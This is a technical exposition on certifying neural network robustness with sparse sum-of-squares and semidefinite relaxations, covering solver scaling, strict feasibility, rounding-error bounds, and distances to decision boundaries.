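Term sparsity groups monomials rather than variables. The polynomial $s^4 - s^2t^2 + t^4$ from the introduction to Gram matrices has no correlative sparsity, because $s$ and $t$ occur in the same term. But among the monomials $s^2$, $st$ and $t^2$, only $s^2$ and $t^2$ need an edge between them. The products of $st$ with the other two are $s^3t$ and $st^3$, which do not occur in the polynomial. The Gram matrix therefore splits into a $2 \times 2$ block for $s^2$ and $t^2$ and a $1 \times 1$ block for $st$.

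The general procedure builds a graph whose vertices are monomials and joins two of them if their product occurs in the problem or is a square. It then adds edges to obtain usable blocks. *TSSOS* (2019) adds every missing edge within each connected component, and also describes a variant that adds only enough edges to make the graph chordal, which gives smaller blocks. The new edges introduce new products, so the procedure can repeat until the graph stops changing.

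Term sparsity can lose accuracy because it excludes products that would cancel in the full certificate. For instance,

$$(x^2 + y)^2 + (xy - x)^2 = x^4 + x^2 + y^2 + x^2y^2.$$

The squares on the left contain $2x^2y$ and $-2x^2y$, which cancel. Since $x^2y$ does not occur on the right, the first round would exclude both squares. This polynomial is also a sum of squares without them, but Newton and Papachristodoulou warn that, in general, the remaining terms may not be enough for an SOS decomposition. The bound stays valid either way, since smaller blocks only restrict which certificates can be used.

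*CS-TSSOS* (2020) combines the two ideas by first dividing the variables into cliques and then applying term sparsity within each clique. The user can raise the relaxation order or the number of rounds to produce a converging sequence of bounds. According to *TSSOS* (Magron and Wang, 2021), the method can handle problems with several thousand variables, such as instances of optimal power flow. That figure doesn't show how large a neural network the method can handle, because power grids connect each node to only a few others. *TSSOS* also describes the Julia library that implements these methods. Newton and Papachristodoulou used the library, as did Yang and colleagues.

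### Experiments on random networks

Newton and Papachristodoulou tested CS-TSSOS on networks with random Gaussian weights, using a four-core processor with 16 GB of memory. They ran it with minimum-order multipliers, which are usually constants, and with second-order multipliers, which have degree two. For quadratic constraints, these settings correspond to orders one and two. They compared the results with DeepSDP and with a dense version of their own method, enlarging the network until the SDP took more than 1,000 seconds.

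In the first test, each layer had two neurons and the number of layers grew. With minimum-order multipliers, the sparse method was much faster than both DeepSDP and the dense method. With second-order multipliers, it still beat the dense method. The 2022 preprint describes this second-order version as less scalable than DeepSDP, while the 2023 journal version describes their scalability as similar. With eight neurons per layer, the second-order version scaled poorly for ReLU networks, but the minimum-order version remained faster than DeepSDP on deep networks. In another test, with the depth fixed at 100 layers and the width increasing, the dense method exceeded the time limit after two neurons per layer.

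For accuracy, they compared the computed bounds with the true set of outputs. The preprint uses a ReLU network with two inputs, two outputs and eight layers of eight neurons. Minimum-order multipliers gave the same bounds as DeepSDP, while second-order multipliers came close to the true output set. The journal version repeats the comparison with five layers of eight neurons and reports times:

| Method | Time | Accuracy |
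|---|---|---|
| Sparse, second-order multipliers | 688 s | near the true output set |
| Sparse, minimum order | 3.3 s | same as DeepSDP |
| DeepSDP | 3.9 s | |
| LayerSDP, another SDP that uses the layers | 15.5 s | same as DeepSDP |

The second-order bounds took about 200 times as long as the minimum-order ones. The sparse method was barely faster than DeepSDP on this network, so its speed advantage appears mainly in deeper networks. Newton and Papachristodoulou also ran α,β-CROWN, which took 4.7 seconds. On a sigmoid network with five layers of 25 neurons, second-order multipliers required too much computation. The minimum-order bounds were tighter than those of α,β-CROWN but took 71 seconds, compared with 39 for α,β-CROWN.

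These tests measure how the computation grows with depth and width. They cannot show how many properties of a trained network the method would prove, because a random network has no correct class and therefore no margin that training has enlarged. Training also affects how tight a relaxation is, as Salman and colleagues showed experimentally. Some random networks are also unusually easy to bound, such as the preprint's sigmoid network with ten layers of 50 neurons, whose outputs shrink almost to a single point. Newton and Papachristodoulou leave real networks to future work.

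### Why wide layers remain the bottleneck

Adding a layer adds another group, while widening the layers enlarges the groups that are already there. For consecutive layers of equal width, the Gram matrices have these sizes before term sparsity divides them further:

| Neurons per layer | Variables per group | Rows at order one | Rows at order two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| 8 | 16 | 17 | 153 |
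| 25 | 50 | 51 | 1,326 |
| 50 | 100 | 101 | 5,151 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 1,001 | 501,501 |

The times that Yang and colleagues report for their tightened order-one relaxation on random binary networks follow the same pattern. With 500 inputs and fully connected layers of 100 neurons, going from two hidden layers to five raised the time from 795 to 1,255 seconds. Width had a much larger effect. For networks with 1,000 inputs, two hidden layers and ten nonzero weights per neuron, the time rose from 13 seconds at a width of 100 to 244 at 200 and 1,203 at 300. With 500 inputs and two layers of 100 neurons, replacing full connections with sparse weights, ten nonzero per neuron, cut the time from 795 to 12.5 seconds.

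A better choice of groups cannot remove this limit. When two layers are fully connected, a chordal extension must join all the neurons in one of them to each other, so two layers of 500 neurons always produce a group of at least 501 variables. At order two, the group's Gram matrix has at least 126,253 rows and takes about 64 gigabytes to store. Smaller groups require a network with fewer connections or fewer undecided neurons. Newton and Papachristodoulou suggest pruning, which removes weights or neurons after training. But a pruned network computes a different function, so a proof about it does not carry over to the original.

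## Solving the semidefinite program and checking the answer

A numerical solver can compute the bound once the relaxation is small enough. But the solver works in floating-point arithmetic and stops when its errors are small, so the verifier still has to turn the output into a bound that holds exactly.

### From the model to a verdict

1. Bound every neuron by propagating intervals or linear bounds from the input set, rounding outward so that the bounds stay valid.
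2. Replace each neuron that is always inactive with 0. For one that is always active, substitute its pre-activation or keep the linear equation.
3. Rescale the remaining variables to a common range, such as $[-1, 1]$.
4. Choose the relaxation order, the groups of variables and any redundant constraints, and build the SDP. Toolboxes such as TSSOS (in Julia) and SOSTOOLS (in MATLAB) compare the coefficients automatically.
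5. Solve the SDP.
6. Repair the multipliers and compute a lower bound $\lambda$ that accounts for all rounding errors.
7. Report "certified" if $\lambda > 0$ and "refuted" if some allowed input has a margin of zero or less. Otherwise report "undecided", or tighten the relaxation and return to step 4.

For a classifier, the verifier repeats this for every competing class.

Rescaling limits how much a small error can change the bound. If a neuron's value can reach 100, its square can reach 10,000, and an error of $10^{-8}$ in the coefficient of that square can change the bound by $10^{-4}$. For a variable $z$ between $l$ and $w$, the substitution is $z = \tfrac12(l + w) + \tfrac12(w - l)\bar z$. In the running example, this gives $y_1 = \tfrac12(1 + \bar y_1)$ and $y_2 = \tfrac14(1 + \bar y_2)$.

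### Interior-point and first-order solvers

Interior-point solvers, such as the commercial program Mosek, keep the matrix strictly positive definite and move it towards the optimum in a few dozen steps. Yang and colleagues used Mosek for their binary networks. The results are accurate, but each step requires solving a linear system with one row per coefficient equation. At order one, a network with $n$ neurons has about $n^2/2$ such equations, so the system has on the order of $n^4$ entries. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a network with 10,000 neurons would need about 10 petabytes of memory.

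Sparsity reduces memory use considerably. *Sparse Sum-of-Squares Layers for Certified Learning* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026), which solves SOS problems repeatedly while training a model, reports 1.7 GiB of memory for a sparse formulation and 160 GiB for a dense one. But wide layers still produce large groups of variables.

First-order solvers use only gradients. Each step takes little computation and memory, but the solvers converge slowly and usually stop at an approximate answer. This is acceptable for verification as long as the answer still yields a valid bound.

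### A valid bound from any multipliers

Dathathri and colleagues guarantee this with a simple correction. Suppose that every variable lies in $[-1, 1]$. Choose any constants $\sigma_j \ge 0$ for the inequalities and any constants $\psi_k$ for the equations, and let

$$q = f - \sum_j \sigma_j g_j - \sum_k \psi_k h_k.$$

On the feasible set, $f \ge q$. Since $q$ is quadratic, we can write it as $q_0 + \tfrac12 w^\top M w$, where $w = (1, z_1, \dots, z_n)^\top$ and $M$ is a symmetric matrix whose top left entry is 0. Let $e$ be the smallest eigenvalue of $M$. Then $w^\top M w \ge e\,\|w\|^2$, and $\|w\|^2 \le n + 1$, so

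$$f \ \ge\ q_0 + \tfrac12 (n+1)\min(e, 0).$$

This holds even if the multipliers are poor. If $e$ is negative, the formula implicitly adds multiples of the redundant constraints $1 - z_i^2 \ge 0$ to make the matrix positive semidefinite. The result is an order-one certificate, and the verifier only has to search for multipliers that make its bound as high as possible.

Using the same correction for every variable can be wasteful. For $f = xy$ on $[-1,1]^2$ without multipliers, $e = -1$ and $n = 2$, which gives $-1.5$, although the true minimum is $-1$. Dathathri and colleagues therefore add a weight $\kappa_i \ge 0$ for each entry of $w$:

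$$f \ \ge\ q_0 - \tfrac12\sum_i \kappa_i + \tfrac12(n+1)\min(e_\kappa, 0),$$

where $e_\kappa$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $M + \operatorname{diag}(\kappa)$. With $\kappa = (0, 1, 1)$ the matrix has no negative eigenvalue, and the bound is exactly $-1$.

The search starts with all $\sigma_j$ and $\psi_k$ at zero and the best $\kappa$ for that choice. For the running example, the rescaled margin is $0.6 - \tfrac12 \bar y_1 + \tfrac12 \bar y_2$, so the starting bound is $0.6 - \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 = -0.4$. This is the same bound obtained by treating each neuron separately. Gradient steps then improve the bound, and the search can stop as soon as it is positive.

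Each step needs an eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue. The Lanczos method approximates it by repeatedly multiplying $M$ by a vector, and each multiplication takes about as much computation as a few forward and backward passes through the network. These steps never store $M$, so memory use grows only linearly with the number of neurons. But the Lanczos method approaches the smallest eigenvalue from above, so the bound can be too high. Dathathri and colleagues therefore compute the final bound with a full eigenvalue decomposition, which took 5 minutes on a large convolutional network, compared with 0.2 seconds for a Lanczos step. This decomposition, which they call exact, also runs in floating-point arithmetic, so a strict proof would need an error bound for the eigenvalue.

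The relaxation has the same optimal value as the one by Raghunathan and colleagues. On small networks, the first-order method's bounds were only slightly worse than those from an interior-point solver. For convolutional networks with about 10,000 and 20,000 neurons, only the first-order method was feasible. But the gap between the certified bounds and the margins found by attacks widened as the networks grew. Dathathri and colleagues conclude that scaling further requires a better relaxation or optimization method.

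### Later methods for large networks

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives a linear bound from SDP theory and uses it in bound propagation. The bound links the neurons of a layer through their Euclidean norm, adds one parameter per layer, and can be tighter than separate bounds on $n$ neurons by a factor of up to $\sqrt n$. The method runs on networks with up to 65,000 neurons.

*(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the relaxation itself. It describes each neuron by two nonnegative numbers, $y$ and $y - v$, and requires the pseudo-average of every product of these numbers to be nonnegative. These products include $y_1(y_2 - u + \tfrac12)$ and $y_2(y_1 - u)$, which made order one exact in the running example.

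To solve the larger problem, Zhang and colleagues write the moment matrix as $YY^\top$, where $Y$ has two columns. For a matrix with 1,785 rows, this leaves 3,570 unknowns instead of about 1.6 million. The product $YY^\top$ is always positive semidefinite, but the problem is no longer convex, so a solver may stop at a local minimum. Such a point is a pseudo-average, so its value is an upper bound on the relaxation's optimum and can't be used to prove anything about the network.

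A proof again needs multipliers that make a certain matrix positive semidefinite. The many nonnegativity constraints allow several sets of multipliers for the same solution, and the set the solver returns may not make the matrix positive semidefinite even if the solution is optimal. Zhang and colleagues therefore search all valid sets for the one that makes the matrix's smallest eigenvalue as large as possible. In tests on 100 ReLU networks, the computed values matched the exact minimum in 95% of cases. Solving time grew roughly linearly with network size, while Mosek's grew cubically.

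### Strict feasibility

The moment relaxation is strictly feasible if some pseudo-average satisfies all the constraints, with every inequality strict, and has a positive definite moment matrix. If the moment relaxation and the SOS problem are both strictly feasible, both reach their optimal values, and these are equal. Interior-point solvers rely on strict feasibility because they move through the interior of the feasible region and stop when the values of the two problems nearly agree. Without an interior, the gap between these values may never close, and the multipliers may grow without limit.

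One inactive neuron is enough to cause this. Suppose that a neuron's bounds are both zero, so that the constraint on its value is $-y^2 \ge 0$, and that the margin contains the term $-y$. The smallest value of $-y$ is clearly 0. An order-one certificate for it has the form

$$-y + \frac{1}{4c} = c\Big(y - \frac{1}{2c}\Big)^2 + c\,(-y^2), \qquad c > 0,$$

which proves only $-y \ge -1/(4c)$. Reaching $-10^{-6}$ takes a multiplier of 250,000, and no finite multiplier reaches 0. On the moment side, $L(y^2)$ must be zero, so the moment matrix has a zero on its diagonal and cannot be positive definite. Replacing $y$ with 0 before building the SDP removes the problem, but the verifier can do this only for neurons that its bounds prove inactive.

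A rarely active neuron causes a milder version of the same effect. If the second neuron in the running example were $\mathrm{ReLU}(u - 0.99)$, its value would lie between 0 and 0.01. The usual quadratic constraint for these bounds gives $L(y_2^2) \le 0.01\,L(y_2) \le 0.0001$, so the smallest eigenvalue of any feasible moment matrix would be at most 0.0001.

### The vanishing interior of deep networks

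Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, measured how this changes with depth. They trained ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer on images reduced to 5 by 5 pixels, and used bound propagation to identify and remove inactive neurons. For each problem, they then computed how large the smallest eigenvalue of a feasible moment matrix could be, using a solver with 512-bit arithmetic. If this value is positive, the relaxation is strictly feasible.

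For handwritten digits, the average fell from $2 \cdot 10^{-5}$ with two layers to $4 \cdot 10^{-9}$ with eight. With ten layers, the solver finished only 18% of the problems and returned slightly negative values, which Ueda and colleagues attribute to numerical error. It finished none of the problems with 16 layers.

They looked for the cause by removing constraints. The ReLU equation $y(y - v) = 0$ and the upper bounds on hidden neurons had the strongest effect, which led to five remedies:

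- dropping the lower and upper bounds on all hidden neurons;
- allowing the ReLU equation an error of up to 0.01;
- letting an inactive neuron take slightly negative values, as a leaky ReLU does;
- rescaling the matrix by the neurons' upper bounds;
- rescaling the weights of each layer.

The table shows how often an ordinary-precision solver reduced the gap to below $10^{-6}$ on full-size digit images. The original relaxation comes from Raghunathan and colleagues, and LayerSDP adds linear constraints to it. For networks with up to six layers, every method solved at least 98% of the problems.

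| Layers | Original | LayerSDP | No hidden bounds | ReLU tolerance | Leaky ReLU | Matrix scaling | Weight scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 88% | 88% |
| 10 | 14% | 2% | 100% | 100% | 4% | 8% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 78% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 66% | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Over all depths, the solver failed to converge on 41% of the problems with the earlier methods. Dropping the bounds made it converge on 88% of those, though convergence alone does not prove a network robust. Neither scaling method did better than the original relaxation, so rescaling reduces rounding errors but does not restore a lost interior. The published formula for weight scaling is wrong for networks with biases. It divides each hidden layer's bias only by that layer's own factor, but the bias must also be divided by the factors of all earlier layers to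 keep the network's function the same.

The experiments are stronger evidence that the solver fails than of why it fails. An eigenvalue near $10^{-10}$ shows that the interior is extremely thin but does not show that it is empty. Ueda and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the smallest eigenvalue, but at any depth this bound is at least the smallest squared norm of a neuron's weights and bias, so it alone cannot explain values near $10^{-10}$ unless some neuron has tiny weights. Without the hidden bounds, the eigenvalue at ten layers was still only about $10^{-9}$, yet the solver converged on every ten-layer problem in the later test.

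Dropping the bounds keeps the method sound but can weaken the result. Ueda and colleagues found little loss compared with LayerSDP, but they could compare only problems on which all the methods converged, which excluded almost all the deep networks. In contrast, Dathathri and colleagues found that neuron bounds mattered on three networks, where replacing interval bounds with tighter ones from CROWN almost closed the gap between the certified bounds and the attacks. A verifier can try the relaxation with and without hidden-layer bounds and keep the better rigorous result.

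Another remedy, facial reduction, rewrites the SDP as a smaller equivalent problem that does have an interior. Ueda and colleagues did not test it, because the rewriting requires solving SDPs, which may be numerically unstable too.

### From numerical output to a proof

An SDP solver reports two optimal values, but neither proves a bound by itself. The value of the moment relaxation is an upper bound on $\tau_d$ if the pseudo-average is feasible. The value of the SOS problem is a lower bound on the minimum only if the SOS identity holds exactly, and solvers allow small violations. A solver could therefore report a lower bound of 0.101 for the running example, although the true minimum is 0.1. Ueda and colleagues avoided Mosek partly because its tolerances can allow inexact equations and slightly negative eigenvalues.

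The remedy is to compute the error and subtract it. Take the order-one certificate with products of two neurons, and suppose that the solver returns $\lambda = 0.1$ with every coefficient off by 0.001:

$$
\begin{aligned}
R = {} & 0.999\,y_2 + 2.001\big(\tfrac12 - y_1 + y_2\big)^2 + 1.999\,y_1\big(y_2 - u + \tfrac12\big) + 2.001\,y_2(y_1 - u) \\
& - 2.001\,y_1(y_1 - u) - 1.999\,y_2\big(y_2 - u + \tfrac12\big).
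\end{aligned}
$$

The multipliers of the inequalities are still positive, so $R \ge 0$ on the feasible set. But $R$ no longer equals $m - 0.1$. Expanding both gives the residual polynomial

$$r = m - 0.1 - R = 0.001\big(-\tfrac14 + \tfrac32 y_1 - \tfrac12 y_2 - 2y_2^2 + 2y_1y_2 - 2uy_1 + 2uy_2\big).$$

Now bound each term over the box $-1 \le u \le 1$, $0 \le y_1 \le 1$, $0 \le y_2 \le \tfrac12$. In the order shown, the terms in the bracket are at least $-\tfrac14$, $0$, $-\tfrac14$, $-\tfrac12$, $0$, $-2$ and $-1$, which add up to $-4$. Hence $r \ge -0.004$, and

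$$m = 0.1 + R + r \ \ge\ 0.1 - 0.004 = 0.096.$$

This is a proof, and it still certifies the property. If the constant in the margin were 0.503 instead of 0.6, the true minimum would still be positive, at 0.003, but the same errors would leave a bound of $-0.001$, which would not certify the property.

The term-by-term estimate is crude, because $r$ never falls below $-0.00025$ on the feasible set, as one can check on the three pieces of the network. But *Formal Proofs for Nonlinear Optimization* (Magron, Allamigeon and colleagues, 2014) points out that finding the residual's exact minimum is as hard as the original problem. The paper scales every variable to $[0, 1]$, so that each monomial lies between 0 and 1 and the residual is at least the sum of its negative coefficients. To avoid new rounding errors, it converts the solver's numbers to fractions and computes the residual exactly. The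 same approach works for a network, because its stored weights are binary fractions. If the solver returns a slightly negative eigenvalue or inequality multiplier, the verifier can set it to zero before computing the residual, which then includes the change.

Magron and colleagues go further and have the proof assistant Coq check the final identity. Their test problems came from the formal proof of Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing. For one with six variables, finding the certificate took 4.8 seconds and checking it took 26.4 seconds.

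The alternative is to remove the residual by rounding the certificate to fractions and projecting it onto the set of exact identities. This preserves the bound but may fail if the problem is not strictly feasible, because the projected matrix can then have a negative eigenvalue. An older Coq procedure that used projection could not finish the six-variable problem within an hour.

For large networks, the number of coefficients limits the precision of the bound. The order-one relaxation of the binary network with 1,784 variables has about 1.6 million coefficient equations. If each were off by $10^{-8}$ and all variables were in $[-1,1]$, the crude estimate would lower the bound by up to 0.016. A certified margin should therefore exceed this accumulated error as well as the solver's tolerance.

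### Rounding in mixed-integer solvers and in the deployed network

Rounding errors can abruptly change a binary network's output, whereas their effect on an SDP bound is gradual. Yang and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose computed pre-activation is $-1.95 \cdot 10^{-14}$. The sign function assigns it $-1$, but the true value could be slightly positive, which would make the output $+1$. A mixed-integer solver that assigns the wrong sign can reject a real attack or accept an impossible one.

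Yang and colleagues therefore used a margin of $10^{-7}$ when determining signs in their mixed-integer comparison. Allowing both signs for values within such a margin keeps the method sound, but excluding those values could make it miss a counterexample. For their own SDP bounds, Yang and colleagues recommend the correction by Magron and colleagues.

Even a rigorous certificate covers only real arithmetic. The deployed network rounds its results, so two processors that add the same numbers in a different order may get slightly different scores. For a ReLU network, one can bound this effect separately. If rounding changes each score by at most $\eta$, it changes the margin by at most $2\eta$, so the deployed network also has the property if $\lambda > 2\eta$. In the running example, where $\lambda = 0.096$, the property would still hold with errors of up to 0.047 per score.

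For sign activations, a small error can flip a neuron, so the constraints themselves must allow for it. If rounding changes a pre-activation by at most $\delta$, replacing $yv \ge 0$ with

$$yv + \delta \ge 0$$

allows either sign whenever $|v| \le \delta$. A bound proved with this constraint, and with an allowance for rounding in the output layer, covers the deployed network as well. It may be lower than the bound for real arithmetic.

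The verifier should also run any counterexample on the implemented network before reporting a fault in it, because the violation may exist only in exact real arithmetic.

### Troubleshooting

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The bound $\lambda$ grows without limit | An encoding error has made the feasible set empty | Substitute a known input and its neuron values into the constraints |
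| The bound exceeds the margin at a known input | A wrong constraint, or an inexact certificate | Test the constraints on real runs, then compute the residual |
| The solver runs out of memory | Too many coefficient equations | Remove decided neurons, split along the layers, or use a first-order method |
| The interior-point solver stops with a large gap | The relaxation has little or no interior | Remove inactive neurons, drop the hidden bounds, or use higher precision |
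| Some multipliers become extremely large | No certificate reaches the optimal value | Eliminate neurons fixed at zero, or accept a slightly lower $\lambda$ |
| A first-order bound stays below zero | Slow convergence or a weak relaxation | Adjust the step sizes, then tighten the neuron bounds or add redundant constraints |
| A low-rank solution fails its optimality test | A local minimum or unsuitable multipliers | Search for other multipliers, or add columns to $Y$ |
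| The bound is positive, but not after subtracting the error | The margin is too small for the solver's precision | Rescale the variables and solve again with a smaller tolerance |
| The deployed network violates a certified property | Rounding in the deployed network, or an encoding error | Include the rounding error in the constraints or the required margin, and recheck the encoding |

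## Distance to the decision boundary, Lipschitz constants and stability as polynomial problems

So far the verifier has fixed a set of inputs and minimized the margin over it. Polynomial constraints can also describe how far an input is from the nearest tie between two classes, and how fast the scores can change. Either quantity gives a radius within which the classification cannot change, without the verifier choosing one in advance. For a controller, the question is often whether the system it steers always settles to an equilibrium. Bounding a single output cannot answer this, because it depends on infinitely many time steps.

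### The nearest tie

Let the network assign class $c$ to the input $\bar x$, with no tie. For a competing class $k$, consider the problem

$$\min_x \ \|x - \bar x\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_k(x) = 0,$$

where $f_k$ is again the margin of $c$ over $k$. Let $\rho$ be the smallest distance over all competing classes. Then the network assigns $c$ to every input closer to $\bar x$ than $\rho$.

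A point with $f_k(x) = 0$ is on the decision boundary only if no third class scores higher than $c$ and $k$. This adds an inequality $F_i(x) \le F_c(x)$ for every other class $i$, and the boundary becomes a semialgebraic set if the scores are polynomials. Alexandr and colleagues prove that dropping these inequalities leaves the smallest distance $\rho$ unchanged, although the distance for an individual class $k$ may change. Let $x^*$ be the nearest point where any class ties with $c$, and suppose that a third class $i$ scores higher than $c$ there. Class $c$ scores higher than $i$ at $\bar x$, so the two scores are equal somewhere on the line segment between $\bar x$ and $x^*$. That point is closer to $\bar x$ than $x^*$ is, which contradicts the choice of $x^*$. The proof uses only continuity, so it also covers ReLU networks.

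In the running example, replace the constant 0.6 with 0.4, so that the margin is $m' = 0.4 - y_1 + 2y_2$. The classes then tie at $u = 0.4$ and $u = 0.6$. For the test input $u = 0$, the following identity proves that no tie is closer than 0.4:

$$u^2 - 0.16 = (u - y_1)^2 + (y_1 - 0.4)^2 - 2y_1(y_1 - u) + 1.6\,y_2 - 0.8\,m'.$$

At a tie, the terms with $m'$ and $y_1(y_1 - u)$ are zero and the others are nonnegative, so $|u| \ge 0.4$. This order-one certificate gives the exact radius in one step.

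### Critical points

For networks with polynomial activations, Alexandr and colleagues find the nearest tie by listing every candidate. At the nearest point, the line from $\bar x$ normally meets the boundary at a right angle, which gives the equations

$$x - \bar x = \lambda \nabla f_k(x), \qquad f_k(x) = 0.$$

With $n_0$ inputs, these are $n_0 + 1$ polynomial equations in $n_0 + 1$ unknowns, the coordinates of $x$ and the multiplier $\lambda$. Keeping the inequalities for the other classes would add one unknown and one equation per class.

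Take a network with two inputs $s$ and $t$, the hidden neurons $s^2$ and $(2t)^2$, and the margin

$$f = 4 - s^2 - 4t^2.$$

The decision boundary is an ellipse. For the test input $(1, 0)$, the equations are

$$s - 1 = -2\lambda s, \qquad t = -8\lambda t, \qquad s^2 + 4t^2 = 4.$$

The second equation requires $t = 0$ or $\lambda = -\tfrac18$. If $t = 0$, then $s = \pm 2$. If $\lambda = -\tfrac18$, the first equation gives $s = \tfrac43$, and the third then gives $t = \pm\tfrac{\sqrt5}{3}$.

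| Critical point | Distance from $(1, 0)$ |
|---|---|
| $(-2, 0)$ | $3$ |
| $(2, 0)$ | $1$ |
| $(\tfrac43, \tfrac{\sqrt5}{3})$ and $(\tfrac43, -\tfrac{\sqrt5}{3})$ | $\sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.816$ |

The radius is therefore 0.816. A search that stopped at the critical point $(2, 0)$ would have overestimated it.

### Homotopy continuation and the Euclidean distance degree

Larger systems need a numerical method that finds all the solutions. Homotopy continuation starts from a system $G(z) = 0$ with known solutions and gradually deforms it into the target system $F(z) = 0$:

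$$H(z, r) = \gamma(1 - r)\,G(z) + r\,F(z), \qquad 0 \le r \le 1.$$

As $r$ increases, each known solution moves along a path. The computer follows the path in small steps, predicting the next point from the tangent and correcting it with Newton's method. For example, Alexandr and colleagues deform $x^3 - 1$ into $x^3 - 4x^2 + 8x - 8$, whose roots are $2$ and $1 \pm i\sqrt3$.

The paths have to run through the complex numbers because real solutions can merge and disappear on the way. With a random complex number $\gamma$, the paths avoid such collisions with probability one. The verifier then discards the non-real solutions and takes the nearest real one.

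The work this takes depends on the number of complex critical points. This number is the same for almost every test input and is called the Euclidean distance (ED) degree of the boundary. It is 4 for an ellipse or a hyperbola, 3 for a parabola and 2 for a circle. The number of real critical points can vary with the test input. If we move the test input in the example from $(1, 0)$ to $(1.8, 0)$, two of the four solutions become non-real, with $s = 2.4$ and $t^2 = -0.44$.

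For a network with $n_0$ inputs, one hidden layer of $n_1$ neurons, the activation $z^d$ and generic weights, Alexandr and colleagues prove that the ED degree is

$$d \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} (d-1)^i, \qquad m = \min(n_0, n_1).$$

The number of critical points is only $2m$ for squares, but $3(2^m - 1)$ for cubes. With 784 inputs and 500 hidden neurons, that is 1,000 for squares and about $10^{151}$ for cubes. Once the hidden layer is wider than the input, extra neurons add no critical points, and for squares the growth is only linear. The formula therefore doesn't support the conclusion of Alexandr and colleagues that the difficulty grows exponentially with the width even if the number of inputs is fixed.

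In deeper networks, narrow layers keep the Euclidean distance (ED) degree low. For example, a network with two inputs, three hidden layers of widths 2, 1 and 1, and squaring activations has a decision boundary of degree eight. The ED degree of this boundary is 16, compared with 64 for a generic plane curve of the same degree.

Most of the critical points are usually not real. For random networks with one very wide hidden layer, the expected number of real critical points grows at most like $d^{n_0/2}$, while the total number grows like $d^{n_0}$. Homotopy continuation still has to follow the paths to the non-real ones.

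### Attention modules and the sizes reached

Alexandr and colleagues also studied lightning self-attention, a form of attention without the softmax. Its input is a matrix $X$ with one column per token, and it computes $VX(X^\top A X)$ with weight matrices $V$ and $A$. Each score is then a cubic polynomial in the entries of $X$. The table compares the ED degrees they found with those of generic cubics:

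| Entries of $X$ | Generic cubic | Lowest for attention | Highest for attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45 | 7 | 39 |
| 6 | 189 | 7 | 143 |
| 8 | 765 | 7 | 479 |
| 9 | 1,533 | 7 | 895 |
| 10 | 3,069 | 7 | 1,155 |

The lowest value occurs when each token has a single entry. $X$ is then a single row $x^\top$, and the boundary has the form $\|x\|^2 (w^\top x) = b$. This boundary is symmetric under rotations around $w$, so all the critical points lie in the plane through $w$ and the test input, however many tokens there are. Alexandr and colleagues attribute such low values to boundaries that depend on only a few linear combinations of the inputs, but that does not explain this case because $\|x\|^2$ depends on every input.

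These counts were found numerically, not proved. The software started from one known solution, moved the weights and the test input around closed loops, and collected the new solutions this produced until no more appeared.

The certification experiments used networks with 8 inputs, 2 classes and a hidden width of 6 or 10. In 80 of the 160 test cases, training had placed a counterexample close to the edge of the allowed ball, and the method rejected all 80. The average time per case ranged from 0.03 to 0.06 seconds with squares and from 4.5 to 5.8 seconds with cubes.

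The cubic networks of width 6 took slightly longer than those of width 10, although for a single hidden layer the formula gives only 189 critical points at width 6, compared with 765 at width 10. A likely reason is that the software followed paths for a generic cubic in both cases, and paths that diverge to infinity are slow to follow.

### Listing critical points or proving a lower bound

An enumeration of critical points is sound only if it finds the one nearest to the input. If the solver loses the path to that point, the reported radius is too large. The Euclidean distance (ED) degree provides a check, since no critical point is missing if the number of distinct solutions equals this degree.

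The equations can also miss the nearest boundary point even when solved exactly. Consider the margin $f = t^2 - s^3$, which a network with three cubic neurons can compute because $6t^2 = (1+t)^3 + (1-t)^3 - 2$. The boundary has a cusp at the origin, which is the nearest boundary point to the test input $(s,t) = (-1, 0)$, at distance 1. But $\nabla f$ is zero at the cusp, so the equation $x - \bar x = \lambda \nabla f(x)$ cannot hold there. A solution elsewhere on the boundary would need $3s^2 + 2s + 2 = 0$, which has no real root.

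The published algorithm starts with an infinite radius and lowers it for each real solution. Here it would find no real solutions and certify every radius, although the input $(\tfrac12, 0)$, at distance 1.5, has a margin of $-\tfrac18$. Adding all points with $f = 0$ and $\nabla f = 0$ to the candidates fixes this. Such points are rare. A polynomial takes only finitely many values where its gradient vanishes, so almost any change to the output bias removes them.

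A lower-bound proof does not depend on having found every candidate. For the ellipse,

$$(s - 1)^2 + t^2 - \tfrac23 = \tfrac34\big(s - \tfrac43\big)^2 - \tfrac14\big(4 - s^2 - 4t^2\big).$$

The last term is zero at a tie, so the distance is at least $\sqrt{2/3}$. The coefficient $-\tfrac14$ is twice the multiplier $\lambda = -\tfrac18$ at the nearest points.

If a quadratic margin is negative at some input, an exact order-one certificate like this exists by the S-lemma, a classical theorem about a single quadratic inequality. Enumerating critical points is therefore no more accurate than the relaxation for one hidden layer of squares. For margins of higher degree, the relaxation may need a higher order, and enumeration is attractive if there are few critical points.

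For ReLU networks, the decision boundary is flat within each region where no neuron switches between active and inactive. Each region therefore contributes at most one critical point per competing class, so the difficulty comes from the number of regions.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a radius

A function $f$ has the Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ on a convex set if $|f(x) - f(x')| \le \Lambda\,\|x - x'\|$ for all points $x$ and $x'$ in the set, and no smaller number works. Applied to a margin, this gives

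$$f_k(x) \ \ge\ f_k(\bar x) - \Lambda_k \|x - \bar x\|.$$

So class $k$ cannot overtake $c$ within the distance $f_k(\bar x)/\Lambda_k$. The smallest of these distances over all competing classes is a certified radius. An upper bound on each $\Lambda_k$ is enough, but bounds twice as large as the true constants halve the radius.

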